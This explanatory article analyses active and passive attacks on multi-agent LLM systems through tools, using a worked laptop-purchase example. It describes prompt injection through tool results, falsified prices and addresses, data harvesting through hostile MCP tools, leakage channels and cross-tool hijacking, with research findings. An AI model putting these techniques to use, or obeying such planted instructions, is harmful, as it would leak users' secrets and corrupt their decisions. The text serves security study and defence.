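# Active and passive attacks through tools in multi-agent LLM systems

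## Agents, messages and tools

A multi-agent LLM system is a group of programs, each built around a large language model (LLM), that divide a task and exchange messages to complete it. Most such systems also call outside tools such as search engines, databases and mail services. An attacker who controls one of these tools, or a point that calls and messages pass through, can change what the programs receive and do, which security researchers call an active attack. In a passive attack, the attacker only watches and draws conclusions. Both work through the system's normal traffic: tool descriptions, requests to tools, the results they return, and the reports that programs write to each other.

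### Agents and the links between them

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop, gives it a role and lets it act. At each turn of the loop, the program gives the model its *context*, which is all the text available to it at that moment: the description of its role, the messages so far, the tools it can use and the results of earlier steps. The model then produces a message for another agent, a request to use a tool, or a final answer. The model cannot open a web page or send an email itself, so the program carries out each tool request, adds the result to the context and runs the model again.

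*Comprehensive Vulnerability Analysis is Necessary for Trustworthy LLM-MAS* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent into a model, a profile, a set of tools and a local memory. The profile, also called the system prompt, is the standing text that gives an agent its role, such as planner, coder or verifier. The memory holds the messages the agent has received and a record of its earlier work. A multi-agent system consists of several such agents that send each other messages about a common task. Some systems add a memory that all the agents share. In the MetaGPT framework, agents play the manager, designer and engineer of a software company and exchange messages through a common pool.

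The system's designer also decides which agents may send messages to which others. He et al. define this communication structure by giving each agent two sets: the agents it may receive messages from and the agents it may send messages to. Together, the sets form a graph called the communication topology, with a dot for each agent and an arrow for each permitted direction.

Three layouts are common. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. In a star, all the other agents communicate only with a central one. In a fully connected layout, every agent can write to every other. Ten agents need nine links in a chain or a star, but 45 when fully connected (in general, n − 1 and n(n − 1)/2). A fact that starts at one end of the ten-agent chain passes through eight other agents before it reaches the far end, and each of them may shorten or rephrase it. In the star, a fact sent from one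 outer agent to another passes only through the central agent, but that agent has to process messages from all the others. In the fully connected layout, agents can send facts to each other directly, but each agent's context fills up with messages from the other nine.

### Two hundred laptops

Suppose a company needs 200 laptops and will pay at most $240,000, or $1,200 each. It keeps this limit secret from outsiders because a seller who knew the figure would have little reason to quote far below it. The company gives the job to three agents.

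The planner takes the order from the company, divides the work and compares offers with the ceiling. It has no tools. The researcher has a web-search tool and looks for suitable machines and prices. The buyer has an email tool and deals with the suppliers. The researcher and the buyer exchange messages with the planner and not with each other, which makes the layout a star with the planner in the middle. (With only three agents it is also a chain, since a star with two arms is a line. The two shapes come apart from the fourth agent on.)

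The researcher and the buyer need some idea of the budget to do their work. The planner tells the researcher to look for machines below $1,200 each, and it gives the buyer the full ceiling so that the buyer can reject offers that are too high. All three contexts therefore contain the secret, although the researcher's contains only the unit price, which anyone who knows the quantity can multiply by 200 to get the ceiling. None of the agents needs to tell a supplier the budget.

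### How agents reach their tools

The researcher connects to its search engine through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to tools. Anthropic proposed MCP in November 2024 (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication*). The application that runs the agent contains an MCP client, which communicates with an MCP server that offers the tools. Some servers run on the user's own machine and others run across the internet (Model Context Protocol, *Architecture*).

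Third parties often run the servers, which is the case He and colleagues have in mind. For example, the design company Figma offers a server for its own product, and Manufact hosts thousands of MCP servers on its cloud (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A company can also keep a server private. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* presents an early version of "tunnels" that connect Claude to servers inside a private network without exposing them to the public internet. In the laptop example, an outside firm runs the search server.

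### One tool call from start to finish

The cycle begins before the researcher has searched for anything, when the client asks the server which tools it has and the server sends back a list. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specifies that each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which formally defines the arguments the tool accepts. An argument is a value that the caller supplies, such as the city in a request for the weather. The search tool's entry might describe a tool that searches the web, returns ten pages with titles and excerpts, and requires one text argument named "query". The client puts this entry into the researcher's context.

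The model normally has only a tool's short description to use in choosing it, and does not see the program that the tool runs. The server's operator supplies the description and can later revise the list of tools. If the list changes, the server should notify any client that has subscribed to such changes.

The model now picks the tool and writes the arguments. The planner has asked for 14-inch business machines with 16 gigabytes of memory, so the researcher writes a query such as "14-inch business laptop 16 GB price for 200 units". The model, not a person, composed this query from everything in its context, including the planner's message with the price limit, though the query omits that limit. Model Context Protocol recommends that a person should always be able to refuse a call, and that the client should show that person the arguments before sending them to the server. An application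 can omit both and still comply with the standard, because they are only recommendations.

The client then sends the server a request with the tool's name and arguments, and the server runs the tool. In this case it passes the query to a search engine, collects the ten best matches and returns them as the result. A result can consist of text, images, sound, links or structured data such as a table of prices. For structured data, the server may publish an output schema in advance, and the client should check the result against it. This check can confirm that the price field contains a number, but not that the number is the correct price.

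If an argument is invalid, such as a delivery date in the past, the server returns a message explaining the error, which the client should pass to the model so it can correct the argument and try again. Since the July release, the protocol keeps no session between calls. If a server needs to link calls, for example to keep a shopping basket, it includes an identifier in its first result, which the model passes back as an argument in later calls.

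When the search results arrive, the client adds them to the researcher's context, the same text that contains the description of the researcher's role and the planner's instructions. The model may decide it has enough information, or it may search again with different words, repeating the cycle from the choice of tool. Suppose after two searches it has three candidates: one at $1,310, one at $1,140 and in stock, and one at $1,085 with an eight-week wait.

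In the last step, the researcher reports to the planner, which is where the multi-agent system differs from a single agent with a search engine. The researcher writes a few sentences of its own instead of forwarding twenty web pages. It might say that the second machine costs $1,140 and can ship at once, that the third is cheaper but slow, and that the first is over the limit. Only these sentences enter the planner's context, so if a page mentioned a delivery charge and the researcher left it out, the planner has no way to notice. The planner could ask for the source, or the designer could have a second agent repeat the search, but neither is usual. According to He and colleagues, most existing frameworks let agents act on messages without verifying them.

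The rest of the purchase follows the same cycle with a different tool. The planner chooses the $1,140 laptop and tells the buyer to get a quotation. The buyer reads the description of its email tool and fills in the recipient, subject and body it asks for. The body requests a price for 200 units but leaves out the budget, so the supplier doesn't learn what the company is prepared to pay. The supplier offers $1,120 each, and its reply reaches the buyer as the result of another tool call, which reads the inbox. The buyer reports the offer to the planner, which calculates a total of $224,000, finds that this is $16,000 under the ceiling and approves it. The buyer then sends the order for the laptops.

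### Agents that belong to someone else

The company's three agents can exchange messages inside a single program. Agents that belong to different organisations need an agreed format, such as the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A). Google launched A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation, and in August 2026 it moved to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), which also houses MCP, according to the foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). An agent publishes a card that lists its abilities and address, and another agent reads the card and sends the first agent a task. The organisation that offers an agent normally runs the agent's server, on its own machines or in a rented cloud. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that the agent sending the task can see only the card, the task's progress and whatever comes back, not the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan.

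The two protocols can be used together. In A2A's example, a mechanic agent at a car repair shop uses MCP to call a diagnostic scanner and A2A to ask a parts supplier's agent whether an item is in stock. If the laptop supplier's sales desk were also an agent, the buyer could ask its question through A2A instead of by email. The supplier's agent might then query a stock database through MCP without the buyer seeing it. Tools are usually said to perform a defined function, often in one exchange, while agents can plan, ask questions back and work on a task for hours. For the buyer, the difference is smaller than this suggests, because either way it receives text that somebody else's software produced.

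### Prompt injection

Designers of these systems think of some text as instructions, such as the planner's request to the researcher, and some as data, such as a web page with laptop prices. The model receives both as one sequence of text. Developers can label the parts and train the model to give more weight to some of them, but the model still has to work out from the words and labels which sentences to carry out and which only to take into account.

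Prompt injection is text that someone places in material a model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. The text may come directly from the user, or it may arrive through a web page, an email, a tool description or a tool result, which is called indirect prompt injection. An out-of-date price on a shop's page can mislead the researcher agent, and then the planner, but it is not an injection because it is not an instruction. An instruction on the same page for any model reading it to recommend this shop and disregard the others is an attempted injection. It succeeds if the researcher does so because of the instruction.

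## The difference between modifying and observing

Long before language models had tools, network engineers distinguished attacks that interfere with a system from attacks that only observe it. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, defines an active attack as an attempt to alter a system's resources or affect their operation, and a passive attack as an attempt to learn or use information from the system without affecting those resources. ITU's *Security Architecture for Open Systems Interconnection for CCITT Applications* (1991), a telecommunications standard better known as X.800, makes almost the same distinction. It defines an active threat as a deliberate, unauthorised change to the state of a system, and a passive threat as unauthorised disclosure of information that leaves the state unchanged.

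### The classical kinds

The two documents name several kinds of both active and passive attacks, and each kind has a counterpart in the laptop purchase.

| Kind | Class | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modification | Active | Alters a genuine message | Changes a price in a search result |
| Insertion | Active | Sends a message that no honest party wrote | Adds an offer from a shop that does not exist |
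| Suppression | Active | Stops a message from arriving | Deletes the supplier's quotation |
| Replay | Active | Sends a genuine message again | Sends the buyer's order a second time |
| Masquerade | Active | Pretends to be another party | Writes to the buyer in the planner's name |
| Eavesdropping | Passive | Reads messages | Reads the researcher's search queries |
| Traffic analysis | Passive | Draws conclusions from the presence, amount, direction and frequency of traffic | Infers from a burst of encrypted email that an order is close |

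Replay is an active attack. ITU lists it among its examples of active threats, and Shirey's entry refers the reader to active wiretapping. Introductory accounts sometimes describe replay as usually passive, perhaps because the attacker begins by recording a message. Recording is passive, but resending the message gives the receiver something it would not otherwise have received. If somebody records the buyer's order for 200 laptops at $1,120 each and sends it again, the company may end up with 400 laptops and a second bill for $224,000, even though the attacker never altered the order.

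Some of these attacks work differently on agents. In ITU's example of modification, a message allowing John Smith to read a confidential file is changed to allow Fred Brown instead. Agents write to each other in ordinary language, so an attacker can change much more than a name. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an attacker can alter the meaning of these messages and make a malicious instruction look like a legitimate task, because agents typically do not authenticate messages cryptographically. Masquerade is also easier, because agents often recognise each other by role descriptions and the course of the conversation, and an attacker can imitate both in writing.

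ITU describes denial of service mainly as suppressing messages or flooding a network with extra ones. In a multi-agent LLM system, an attacker can also deny service while letting every message through, if the altered text persuades the agents to decline the work. The experiments in *To trust or not to trust* (2025) included an agent-in-the-middle attack, which intercepts and rewrites the messages between one agent and the others. In one version, the attack aimed to make the system refuse its task, and the researchers measured success as the share of queries refused.

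### A test for systems that act at random

Both definitions depend on whether the attacker changes the system, which is harder to establish for agents than for a file server. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the program that runs it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the researcher receives the same order twice, it may word its search differently the second time, see different pages and recommend a different machine. If the company compares a run that somebody watched with one that nobody watched, it will probably find differences that no attacker caused.

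The comparison has to be between probabilities. An attack on a multi-agent system is passive if everything that the honest components send, receive and do has the same probability distribution with the attacker as without. Let T stand for the complete record of a run, with every message, tool call, result and action of the honest components. The condition is then

P(T = t with the attacker) = P(T = t without the attacker), for every possible record t.

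If the equation fails for any record, the attack is active. Neither document states the condition this way, but it gives "changing the state of the system" an exact meaning for programs that rarely behave the same way on two runs.

The honest components are the parts that the attacker does not control. When the attacker runs the search server, these are the company's three agents, the client, the email tool and the supplier. "Without the attacker" then means that an honest search server offers the same service, since removing the server would change every run.

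Suppose the planner picks a certain supplier in 30 per cent of ordinary runs, and an attacker raises this to 60 per cent. Any single attacked run could have happened without the attack, so the attack is visible only in the frequencies across runs. The distribution must also cover the whole record jointly, not one entry at a time. For example, suppose a shop's price is $1,100 on half of all days and $1,140 on the other half, and the researcher looks it up twice in each run. An honest server returns the same price both times. If a dishonest server picks one of the two prices at random for each search, each search still returns each price half the time, but the two searches disagree in half of all runs.

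Nobody can detect a passive attack by examining the honest components' records, because the records look the same on average whether or not the attacker is there. The evidence, if any exists, is with the attacker. An active attack does change the records, though a small change may take many runs to detect. To notice that the frequency of a choice has risen from 30 to 40 per cent, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change, the company would need about 360 runs with the attacker and another 360 without. A company that buys laptops once a year will never have that many runs, so it would do better to check the price with the shop.

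Strict equality is slightly too demanding in one respect. A tool that copies each query before answering may answer a few milliseconds late, which is a change in what the client receives. The delay matters if some component reacts to it, for instance by giving up on a slow server. If none does, it is reasonable to leave such detail out of the record and count the attack as passive. (A defender with a precise clock might still notice the delay.)

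### What an observer gains

A passive attacker leaves the purchase as it was, so a measure of the attack has to look at what the attacker learns. Take the company's ceiling as the secret. Before the search, the best the search server's operator can do is to name the most probable ceiling. After reading the query, the operator can name the ceiling that is most probable given that query. The attacker's gain is the difference between the two chances of being right:

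gain = Σ P(o) × max P(s | o) − max P(s)

Here *s* ranges over the possible secrets and *o* over the attacker's possible observations. The sum averages over these observations because some may reveal more than others.

Suppose the operator knows from earlier purchases that the ceiling is $200,000, $220,000, $240,000 or $260,000, and has no reason to prefer one of them. A guess has a 25 per cent chance of being right. Then the researcher searches for "200 laptops under $1,200". The operator multiplies the two numbers and gets the ceiling, $240,000. If the researcher always puts the price limit into its query, the same multiplication works for the other three ceilings, whose limits are $1,000, $1,100 and $1,300. The operator's chance of being right rises to 100 per cent, a gain of 75 percentage points.

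The query in the original run, "14-inch business laptop 16 GB price for 200 units", left out the limit. The operator gains nothing from it only if the researcher would have written it with the same probability under all four ceilings, which is not certain. The researcher has the limit in its context and might look for better machines if the limit is high. Suppose it adds the word "premium" in 80 per cent of runs under the two higher ceilings and in 20 per cent under the two lower ones. The operator's best guess is then one of the higher ceilings if the word appears and one of the lower ones if it does not. Either guess is right 40 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent without the query, so the operator gains 15 percentage points even though the query omits the limit.

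The figure depends on what the attacker already believes. An operator who already thought $240,000 was 70 per cent likely gains only 30 percentage points from a query that confirms it. The formula also counts a near miss as a failure, although a seller who knew the ceiling to the nearest $5,000 would be almost as well off as one who knew it exactly. Where that matters, the secret can be defined as a range of values.

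The value of this information depends on how the operator uses it. In the honest purchase, the supplier offered $1,120 per machine. If the operator tells the supplier the ceiling, the supplier can ask for $1,195 instead. The planner approves the $239,000 total because it is under the ceiling, and the company pays $15,000 more than it needed to.

The buyer now receives a different quotation, so the honest components' record has changed over the purchase as a whole. Judging each step separately is clearest. Reading the query is passive, and the higher quotation is an offer that any supplier is free to make. This fits Shirey's definition, which covers using information as well as learning it. According to the glossary, a passive attack may also supply the data for a second stage.

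### One false price

The operator can also change a result. In the honest run, the researcher found a machine at $1,310, one at $1,140 that was in stock, and one at $1,085 with an eight-week wait. Suppose the server instead reports the second machine's price as $1,240. The result passes a check against the output schema because $1,240 is a valid number. The researcher tells the planner that two of the three machines are over the limit, so the planner chooses the $1,085 machine with the eight-week wait.

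A quotation from the supplier would have exposed the false price, but the buyer never requests one for a machine that the planner has ruled out. The company orders the slow machine at $1,085. It pays $217,000, which is $7,000 less than in the honest run, and gets its laptops two months late. An active attack does not have to cost the victim money, and the operator may only have wanted to help the firm that sells the slow machine. An active attack also does not require prompt injection, since a false price is not an instruction.

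Researchers usually measure such attacks by the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reached the stated goal. This rate can overstate the attack's effect, because the same outcome can occur without an attack. If the planner chooses the slow machine in 85 per cent of attacked runs and in 10 per cent of runs without an attack, the attack success rate is 85 per cent, but the attack accounts for only 75 percentage points of it. This is the same subtraction as in the gain formula, applied to what the system does instead of what the attacker knows.

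### Aim and means

Shirey introduces the two definitions to sort attacks by intent. Intent usually matches method, because an attacker who wants to change a purchase has to interfere with it, while one who wants to know about it can often just read. But intent and method are separate properties, and an attack can combine them in four ways.

| | Means: observe | Means: interfere |
|---|---|---|
| **Aim: learn** | Passive. The search operator reads the price limit in a query. | Active. A supplier sends the buyer questions designed to draw out the ceiling. |
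| **Aim: change** | Passive so far. An attacker records an order in order to replay it later. | Active. The search server returns a false price. |

Whether an attack is active depends only on the attacker's means, regardless of the goal. An attacker cannot change a purchase just by watching, so the lower left cell contains preparations, which become an active attack when the attacker sends the first message. The upper right cell is more confusing because the attacker wants information, as an eavesdropper does, but the attack is active because the attacker gets that information by making the agents do something.

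The supplier who wants to know the buyer's ceiling might reply to the buyer's request that a budget figure would help it work out the best discount. This reply enters the buyer's context, and the buyer then writes an answer that it would not otherwise have written. Both changes appear in the record of the honest components, so the attack is active even though the supplier only wants to learn the ceiling.

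The gain formula still applies. If the buyer reveals the ceiling in 40 per cent of runs, whatever the ceiling is, and gives no hint in the rest, the supplier guesses correctly with a probability of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.25, or 55 per cent. This is a gain of 30 percentage points over the 25 per cent it would achieve without hints. Probing questions that an attacker sends to find out which agents talk to each other belong in the same cell. They are a research direction proposed by He and colleagues.

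A remaining difficulty is that honest suppliers also ask about budgets. If they ask as often and in the same words, the dishonest supplier's question does not change the distribution, and that supplier differs from the honest ones only in reading the answer with bad intentions. The test then classifies the attack as passive, which seems right to me only in the sense that the buyer had nothing unusual to notice.

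When a tool works normally but secretly copies what passes through it, the copying is passive under the distribution test as long as the agents send the same requests and get the same results as they would with a tool that doesn't copy anything. The email tool postmark-mcp is a real case. Such copying can seem active because it involves deceiving users about what the tool does. The ITU standard uses a similar example, a relay that also copies messages to an unauthorised channel, to illustrate a Trojan horse, which is a component with an unauthorised function in addition to its authorised one. The standard does not specify whether such a relay is active or passive.

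If an attacker breaks into an honest firm's server to install the copying function, the break-in is a separate, active attack on the firm, because it changes the server. An operator who built the tool with that function from the beginning does not need to break in. Shirey would count this operator as an insider, someone who has authorised access but uses it in a way that the party granting it did not approve. The company chose to send its queries to the search server, and it cannot see what the server does with them afterwards.

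The same operator can copy queries one day and falsify prices the next. Similarly, He et al. note that an attacker who intercepts messages between agents on different servers can both steal their contents and inject instructions or misinformation. "Active" and "passive" therefore describe what an attacker does at a given step, and an attacker's position in the system may allow either.

### Attacks by component and goal

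The most general formulation of attacks on multi-agent systems comes from He and colleagues, and it sorts them along different lines. The attacker picks a component of the system and looks for the version of it that best serves a goal:

arg max Evaluator(S_MA, Q, G), over all S in Θ_S

S_MA is the multi-agent system, Q is the first request it receives, and G is the attacker's goal. S is the component under attack, and Θ_S is the set of versions of that component that the attacker can put in place. The evaluator is a function that scores how far the attack achieves the goal, and "arg max" means the S with the highest score.

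The component can be an agent's model, profile or tools, the communication between agents, the environment they work in, or the first request itself. Communication includes the permitted links, the messages and any rules for deciding which messages to trust. The paper then groups the attacker's goals under four headings, each with its own evaluators:

- harmful behaviour, such as running destructive programs, which a test run or a second model can judge
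- exhausted resources, measured by the length of outputs, computing time or the number of tool calls
- degraded performance, measured by accuracy on the system's task
- leaked private information, measured by how closely the system's outputs match the secret.

Attackers also vary in how much they know about the system. They may know only what an ordinary user knows, know everything, or fall somewhere in between. For example, an attacker might guess the communication structure of a simulated software company from the jobs such a company needs to fill.

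The false price fits this scheme easily. The component is the search tool, Θ_S contains all the results the server could return, the goal is an order for the slow machine, and the evaluator is the share of runs that end in one. Reading the query fits less well, because the operator leaves the results unchanged and chooses only how to interpret the query. The component is still the search tool and the goal is now to learn the ceiling, but the formula has no variable for the operator's choice. An evaluator that compares the system's outputs with the secret may also miss the leak, because the ceiling leaked through a tool call and need not appear in the final answer.

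The category of privacy leakage covers both active and passive attacks. In their table of security benchmarks for single agents, He and colleagues mark both InjecAgent and PrivacyLens as tests of privacy leakage. InjecAgent places instructions in the results that tools return, an active attack that succeeded against GPT-4 in 33 to 47 per cent of cases. PrivacyLens examines what agents disclose during ordinary tasks, with no attacker steering them, and GPT-4 leaked information in 25.68 per cent of cases. A defence against planted instructions could lower the InjecAgent figure without changing the PrivacyLens one.

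The formulation can capture the distinction with one added condition. If Θ_S contains only versions of the component that leave the honest components' distribution unchanged, the attacker is passive, and the gain formula can serve as the evaluator. Without this condition, the attacker chooses from a larger set that includes every passive option, so an attacker who interferes can always learn at least as much as one who only observes. However, learning more than a passive attacker requires changing the agents' behaviour, which a defender might detect.

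## What a tool can read and what it can change

The firm that runs the search server reads the researcher's queries and writes the results. It cannot directly see the planner's messages, the buyer's emails or the final order, but some of their contents can still reach it. A line in a search result can also end up in an email that the firm never handles. The extent of the firm's influence depends on the routes that information takes through the system.

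El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, divide these routes into seven channels. Their benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, looks for private data in each of them:

- C1: the final output, such as the report to the company that 200 laptops are on order
- C2: the messages between agents
- C3: the arguments that agents send to tools
- C4: the results that tools return
- C5: memory, which agents may share and which can last from one session to the next
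- C6: logs and other records that the system keeps of its own operation
- C7: files and stored records that the work produces.

The researchers call C2 and C5 internal because agents coordinate through them, and the other five external because they cross the system's boundary. In one healthcare workflow they audited, a scheduling agent produced a faultless appointment confirmation but sent a second agent the patient's complete medical record, which a check of C1 alone would have missed.

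Each test task has a set V of sensitive fields and a smaller set A of fields that the task requires. In the median task, V has 29 fields and A has three. A leak occurs if some field v outside A turns up in some channel Cj:

v ∈ V \ A and sim(v, content(Cj)) > τ

Here sim measures how closely the channel's content matches the field, and τ is the threshold for a match, so a paraphrase can count as well as an exact copy. The allowed fields can differ by channel. For example, the laptop ceiling is allowed in the planner's message to the buyer (C2) but not in a search query (C3).

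Half of the benchmark's tasks have no attacker, so they show what a passive observer of a channel would read. The large-scale results show that messages between agents leak more often than final outputs, but they cover only C1, C2 and C5, and leave out C3 and C4, the two channels that every tool uses.

### Six points of contact

Some tools can also access C5 or C7. The tool's description and the requests that an MCP server can send back to the client are two more points of contact, but they have no channel of their own in the model. In the table, the operator is whoever controls the tool, and the tool runs on the operator's own server.

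| Point of contact | Who writes it | Who reads it | What a hostile operator learns | What a hostile operator can alter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | The operator | The model of every agent that has the tool | Little, apart from the fact that a client fetched it | Which tool the agent chooses, when, and what it puts in the arguments |
| Arguments (C3) | The calling agent | The operator | Everything the agent includes | Nothing directly, though descriptions and earlier results influence what the agent writes |
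| Result (C4) | The operator | The calling agent, and other agents through its messages | Nothing new until the agent reacts | Facts, error messages and any instructions in the text |
| Requests back to the client | The operator | The client, which may pass them to the user or a model | The answers | What the user has to answer or the model has to write |
| Shared memory (C5) | Agents, and any tool with write access | Every agent with access, perhaps in later sessions | All entries if the operator hosts the memory, otherwise only what agents copy into arguments | Entries in a memory it hosts, otherwise only what agents store from its results |
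| Files (C7) | Agents and tools | Agents and people who open them later | The contents of files that agents hand over | The contents of files that the tool returns or edits |

A tool's description gives the operator influence before any agent has called the tool. It includes the input schema, and each argument is in effect a request for data. *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a restaurant-booking tool that requests health information, supposedly to prevent allergic reactions, an explanation the model cannot check.

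Operators can also add annotations that describe how a tool behaves. Model Context Protocol (2025) requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A client can ignore annotations, but the model needs a tool's name, description and schema to choose and call it.

The search operator receives slightly more than the arguments. Since the July 2026 release of the Model Context Protocol, every request includes the client's capabilities and should normally identify the client too (*Key Changes*, 2026). The operator therefore usually knows which application is calling.

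During a call, an MCP server can send the client three kinds of request. Elicitation requests missing information from the user, sampling requests text from the client's model, and roots requests the list of directories the server should work in. Zhao and colleagues describe a restaurant tool that abuses elicitation by offering a free meal to users who enter their government ID number. The search server could likewise request the laptop budget from someone at the company, even if the three agents never disclosed it. In their example of sampling abuse, a poem generator has the user's model write advertising copy at the user's expense. A server can also request that the client include context from all its servers when sampling, so the response sent back to the operator may draw on other tools' data.

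Since the July release, a server may make these requests only while it is handling a request from the client (Model Context Protocol, 2026). It returns a provisional result that lists what it needs, and the client repeats the original call with the answers attached. In AgentLeak's terms, the server's request travels in C4 and the client's answer in C3. Sampling and roots will keep working for at least twelve months, but new software should not adopt them. One replacement that Model Context Protocol suggests for roots is passing directories as ordinary tool arguments, which moves the same information into C3 without hiding it from the operator.

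A tool operator's access to shared memory depends on who hosts it. If the agents' own software keeps the memory, the operator of a search tool can reach it only through the agents, which may store a search result there or copy an entry into a later query. If the memory is itself a tool on someone's server, the server's operator can read and change every entry. Files can carry false information to people as well as agents. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a server returns a genuine system log but adds a note that any security problems in it have already been resolved. An agent that reads the log to judge whether the system is safe may believe the note.

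A server that runs on the user's own machine may have access to much more than the table shows. Unless the user restricts the server, it can read files that no agent has passed to it. Zhao and colleagues describe a launch setting that gives the server access to the machine's entire file system.

### When each point is exposed

Zhao and colleagues classify attacks by the part of the MCP server that carries them out. Every server has metadata (such as its name and description), configuration settings and start-up code, which correspond to categories A1, A2 and A3. A server can also offer tools, resources and prompts. A resource is data with its own address, such as a log file, and a prompt is a template that helps a user write a request. An attacker can misuse the metadata, program or output of each of these, which adds nine categories: A4 to A6 for tools, A7 to A9 for resources and A10 to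 A12 for prompts.

The paper also shows where the categories arise in an agent's work:

1. The application reads its configuration, then launches each local server or connects to each remote one (A1, A2, A3).
2. It fetches the descriptions of what the servers offer and shows some of them to the user (A1, A7, A10).
3. The user writes a request and may attach a resource or a prompt. The server runs the program behind it (A8, A11), and the output joins the request (A9, A12).
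4. The model reads the server and tool metadata, the context and the request, and chooses an action (A1, A4).
5. If the action is a tool call, the server receives the arguments and runs the tool (A5).
6. The application adds the call and its result to the context (A6) and returns to step 4, until the model gives a final answer.

Steps 4 to 6 may repeat many times for a single request. A tool's description is in the model's context at every decision, including those unrelated to the tool. Once a result enters the context, it stays there, so a false price from the first search is still present when the model writes its third query. The false price can also influence later requests in the same conversation.

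Zhao and colleagues treat servers as active attackers, but their categories also include passive attacks. Secretly copying the arguments at step 5 is passive, although they place it in A5 with programs that damage the user's machine. Using a description to ask for unnecessary data, which belongs to A4, is active.

### How other agents' data reaches a tool

The buyer never uses the search server, but information it reads can still reach that server. Suppose a supplier called Northfield has quoted $1,120 per laptop. The buyer finds the quotation in its inbox and reports it to the planner, which asks the researcher whether the price is competitive. With that message in its context, the researcher searches for "Northfield 14-inch business laptop 200 units $1,120". The search operator now knows the supplier and its price, although it has no access to the company's email. The information arrived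 as a tool result (C4), passed through two messages (C2) and left as an argument (C3), without any attacker interfering.

An agent may leave the price out at any of these steps. Suppose the buyer includes it in 90 per cent of its reports, the planner passes it on in half of those cases, and the researcher puts it into a given query 40 per cent of the time. For a single search, the chance that the operator sees the price is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 18 per cent. If the researcher searches three times and decides independently each time, the chance rises to 0.45 × (1 − 0.6³), or about 35 per cent. More searches cannot raise it above 45 per cent, because in the other 55 per cent of runs the price never enters the researcher's context.

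The same limit applies to any secret. An agent's tool calls become part of its context, so someone who read the whole context could guess the secret at least as well as someone who read only the calls. Information that never enters the researcher's context, even as a hint, cannot reach the search operator through the researcher. It could still reach the operator through another agent, for instance if the operator also ran the company's email tool.

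*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) measured how information spreads between agents in 485 scenarios without an attacker. The same tasks were run with two agents and with larger groups, in which agents communicated through a coordinator, with their peers or through a hierarchy. Disclosure to the additional agents, which is zero by definition with two agents, reached as much as 52.2 per cent in the larger groups, while the overall leakage rate stayed between 60.6 and 62.8 per cent. The choice of software framework changed leakage by a factor of about 150, so the layout alone does not predict how much a system leaks.

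Adding an agent with a tool makes the tool's operator another possible recipient of the system's data. Such recipients are hard to trace because the record of a tool call shows what left the system, but not necessarily who obtained it. Ogundoyin and Ikram note that only two of the seven channels, messages between agents and reads from shared memory, identify who receives the data.

### How a result reaches agents that never called the tool

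Results travel along the same links in the opposite direction. Suppose the search server returns a genuine page about Northfield but replaces the sales department's email address with one its operator controls. The researcher reports the address to the planner, the planner gives it to the buyer, and the buyer sends its request for a quotation there. The search server has no connection to the email tool, yet its operator has chosen where an email goes and can read it. Any reply the operator sends enters the buyer's context through the inbox, as the result of an apparently unrelated tool.

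The false address reaches the buyer only if the researcher and then the planner repeat it. There is a good chance that they will, because the researcher's report is meant to pass on facts. An agent summarising a page is more likely to leave out a planted instruction, but the instruction may not need to be passed on if the agent that called the tool can already carry it out. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a memo tool that saves a memo as requested, then returns a result containing an instruction to email the contents to an outside address. The researcher in the laptop purchase has no email tool, so a similar instruction would have to reach the buyer through the planner.

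Disconnecting the search server does not remove the false address from the three agents' contexts, or from the shared memory if one of them has stored it there.

### Cross-tool harvesting and polluting

Instead of waiting for an agent to call its hostile tool, an operator can get the agent to call it whenever the agent uses another, honest tool, which researchers call the "victim". Li, Cui and colleagues studied this attack on single agents with many tools, which developers often import in bundles, in *Les Dissonances*, a paper for the NDSS security conference of February 2026. The attack first gets the hostile tool into the sequence of calls, then uses that position to collect ("harvest") or corrupt ("pollute") data belonging to the other tools.

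An agent selects tools on the basis of their descriptions and its current context, S. Let T* be the set of tools that it would most probably select without the attack, and let m be the hostile tool. The paper counts the selection as hijacked if

P(T* ∪ {m} | S) ≥ P(T* | S) + ε, for some ε > 0

The attack must meet two conditions. The agent must be more likely to choose its usual tools together with an added tool, m, than the usual tools alone. Its work with m must also stay close in meaning to its work without m, so that the task appears to proceed normally. The attack is still active because it adds a call to the record.

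Operators usually present a hostile tool as a helper. For example, a Yahoo tool for financial news requires a company's stock-market symbol, so it seems sensible to first call a tool that converts company names into symbols. In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini called such a helper even though it knew the symbols and could use the news tool correctly without it. Other hostile tools are described as formatting data as required, checking another tool's result or handling errors. An operator can also compete with an honest tool by describing the hostile one in terms the model tends to favor. When researchers advertised a hostile search tool as fast, an agent based on Qwen2.5 chose it over Google Search for all 30 test queries.

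Next, the hostile tool obtains the data. In LangChain and Llama-Index, the two frameworks in the study, tools cannot read each other's results directly, but the agent keeps those results in its context and may supply them to the hostile tool if that tool's schema includes a parameter for them. One test tool was described as checking a location the user had typed against the user's actual location. It received the user's physical address whenever the agent knew it. This harvesting moves data from one tool's results (channel C4), or from elsewhere in the context, into another tool's arguments (channel C3).

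A hostile tool can pollute data before or after the victim tool runs. If it runs first, it can return altered input for the victim. In one example, it replaces a neutral search for videos about a political candidate with a search for scandals, so a legitimate video service returns results for the wrong query. If it runs afterwards, it receives the victim's output and returns a changed version. Another of the researchers' tools was presented as a check on financial data but raised the share price in that data by 10 per cent.

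### How Chord tested real tools

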